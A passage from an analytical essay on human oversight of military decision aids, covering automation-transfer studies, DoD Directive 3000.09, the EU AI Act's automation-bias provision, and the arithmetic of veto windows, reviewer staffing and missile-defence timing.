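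Aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the transfers. They answered about 84% of the questions testing this understanding correctly, compared with 64% when transfers were forced. But one question asked which tasks had been automated, and people may simply remember their own choices better. Aviators did slightly worse on questions about the immediate state of the displays when they controlled the transfers. Their overall workload did not change significantly.

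Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary transfers produced better-calibrated trust. Their main evidence is that aviators spent less time looking at tasks the automation was doing, especially fuel management. But they set the automation to perform at about 80% in every session (85% for tracking), and looking less at such imperfect automation could just as well be a sign of complacency. To show calibration, they would have had to vary the automation's performance and test whether the aviators checked it more when it performed worse and less when it performed better.

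The most surprising conclusion is that the extra panel increased workload (η² = .35, a large effect) and impaired multitasking and monitoring. The Army report's own averages seem to contradict this. The report reverses the sign of the multitasking and monitoring scores so that higher numbers mean more workload. With the original signs restored, the average multitasking score is better with the panel (about 0.80) than without it (about 0.63), and the monitoring score is slightly better too. The panel had no significant effect on any other individual workload measure, and the aviators' ratings of their workload hardly differed.

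The claim that aviators predicted events better without the panel has a similar problem, because the averages are 63% with it and 29% without it. Either the table or the interpretation is probably reversed, so the study is not sound evidence against transparency. It also set no deadline for accepting a suggested transfer and did not test whether aviators followed wrong advice. Its recommendation to make transfers voluntary by default and reserve forced ones for emergencies is sensible, but commanders most need evidence about emergencies. In Tatasciore and Loft's vehicle-assignment study, which did have a deadline, transparency helped people but did not remove the harm from time pressure.

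### Rules that rest on human judgement

Laws and military policies usually deal with misuse by giving a person responsibility for the decision. The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a minimum time for deciding or require a person to approve every shot.

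The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises, including those that protect crewed ships and bases from attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. Its more specific rules on displays require that trained operators can readily understand them, see the system's status and know how to turn its functions on and off. A display that met those rules might have reminded the tactical director in the second Patriot shootdown that the batteries were in automatic mode. But the directive governs weapons, so it offers much less guidance on software that only helps staff choose targets.

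Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of this tendency, to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a command aid built only for an army.

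Making people aware of automation bias also helped least in the experiments. A warning alone did little for the students Bahner and colleagues tested, and in Skitka's flight simulator, teaching students about automation errors did not reduce omissions. The evidence would better support a rule requiring overseers to practise with realistic failures than one requiring only that they know about the bias.

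### What can a person do with a few seconds?

A duty to supervise achieves little if the supervisor can't tell good recommendations from bad in the time available. Someone with no time to check vetoes right and wrong advice at the same rate, so *c* equals *w* in the earlier formula. If the aid is right 90 times in 100 and the operator blindly vetoes a tenth of its recommendations, there will be 18 errors instead of the 10 that would result from accepting them all, even though the operator has met the duty to supervise.

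A short veto window is useful when the operator already has information that the aid lacks. An officer who has just heard that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning without its transponder can stop an engagement in a second or two, because the slow part, learning about the aircraft, is already done. Briefings and good communications may therefore do more to make a veto useful than a few extra seconds of looking at the same screen.

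Commanders can also decide in advance where, when and against what an automatic mode may fire. For example, they might allow it to fire only at objects moving faster than any aircraft in the area. This means fewer hurried decisions and leaves time to discuss the rule. But no rule can cover every case, and this one would not have saved the US Navy F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003, because the system was firing at a false missile track.

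An operator who has only seconds and no independent information may serve mainly to take responsibility for a decision that the machine has in effect made. That role may still matter legally, but it shouldn't count as a safeguard unless exercises show that operators prevent more harm by stopping bad engagements than they cause by stopping good ones.

### More time or more people?

Many military decisions are hurried only because commanders have chosen a fast pace. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first day of the 2026 war against Iran, for example. If one person took 20 minutes to review each target, reviewing them all would take about 333 hours. Forty-two people in eight-hour shifts, with 14 working at a time, could finish within 24 hours. If the 20-minute assumption holds and the review starts early enough, the problem is staffing rather than reaction time. Palantir later changed Maven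 to flag inconsistent intelligence, which could help such a team decide where to look first.

Adding people should also be judged by whether it increases disuse, the rejection of good advice. The operator in the earlier example catches half of an aid's wrong recommendations and overrules a tenth of its right ones. Adding a second checker with the same abilities could help or hurt, depending on who has the power to reject the advice. The calculation again assumes that the aid is right 90 times in 100, and also that the two people judge independently.

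| Rule | Wrong advice caught | Right advice overruled | Errors per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follow the aid | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| One person checks | 50% | 10% | 14 |
| Either of two people can reject | 75% | 19% | 19.6 |
| Both must agree to reject | 25% | 1% | 8.4 |

Letting either person reject the advice catches the most wrong recommendations but produces the most errors overall. That may be the right choice for a planned strike on a building, where wrongly rejecting a valid target often only delays the strike. Similarly, the EU AI Act usually requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. For missile defence, where rejecting a correct warning could mean losing the ship, it would be better to require both people to agree before rejecting the advice, if they had time to confer. Neither rule helps much if both people consult the same outdated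 database, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

Some defensive decisions leave no time for a second opinion. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. It then arrives in about 93 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 31 seconds at 900. The crew must decide sooner than that, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile and the crew may want to fire again if it misses. A rule that added a 30-second pause would in effect forbid defence against the faster missile.

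The Air Force's 2003 rule that Patriot units must ask permission before firing had a similar problem. The case for automatic fire is strongest when the threat is unmistakable, time is very short and few friendly or civilian aircraft are near. It is much weaker when the aid must tell an attacker from an airliner, because firing quickly then also makes shooting down an airliner more likely.

Even these deadlines depend partly on equipment. For a radar aircraft at 8,000 metres, the horizon for the same low-flying missile is about 377 kilometres away. Real radars may not pick out a small missile against the sea that far away, but detecting the faster missile at even a third of that distance would give the crew more than two minutes. That is enough time to read the aid's advice, compare it with the raw data and ask someone else.
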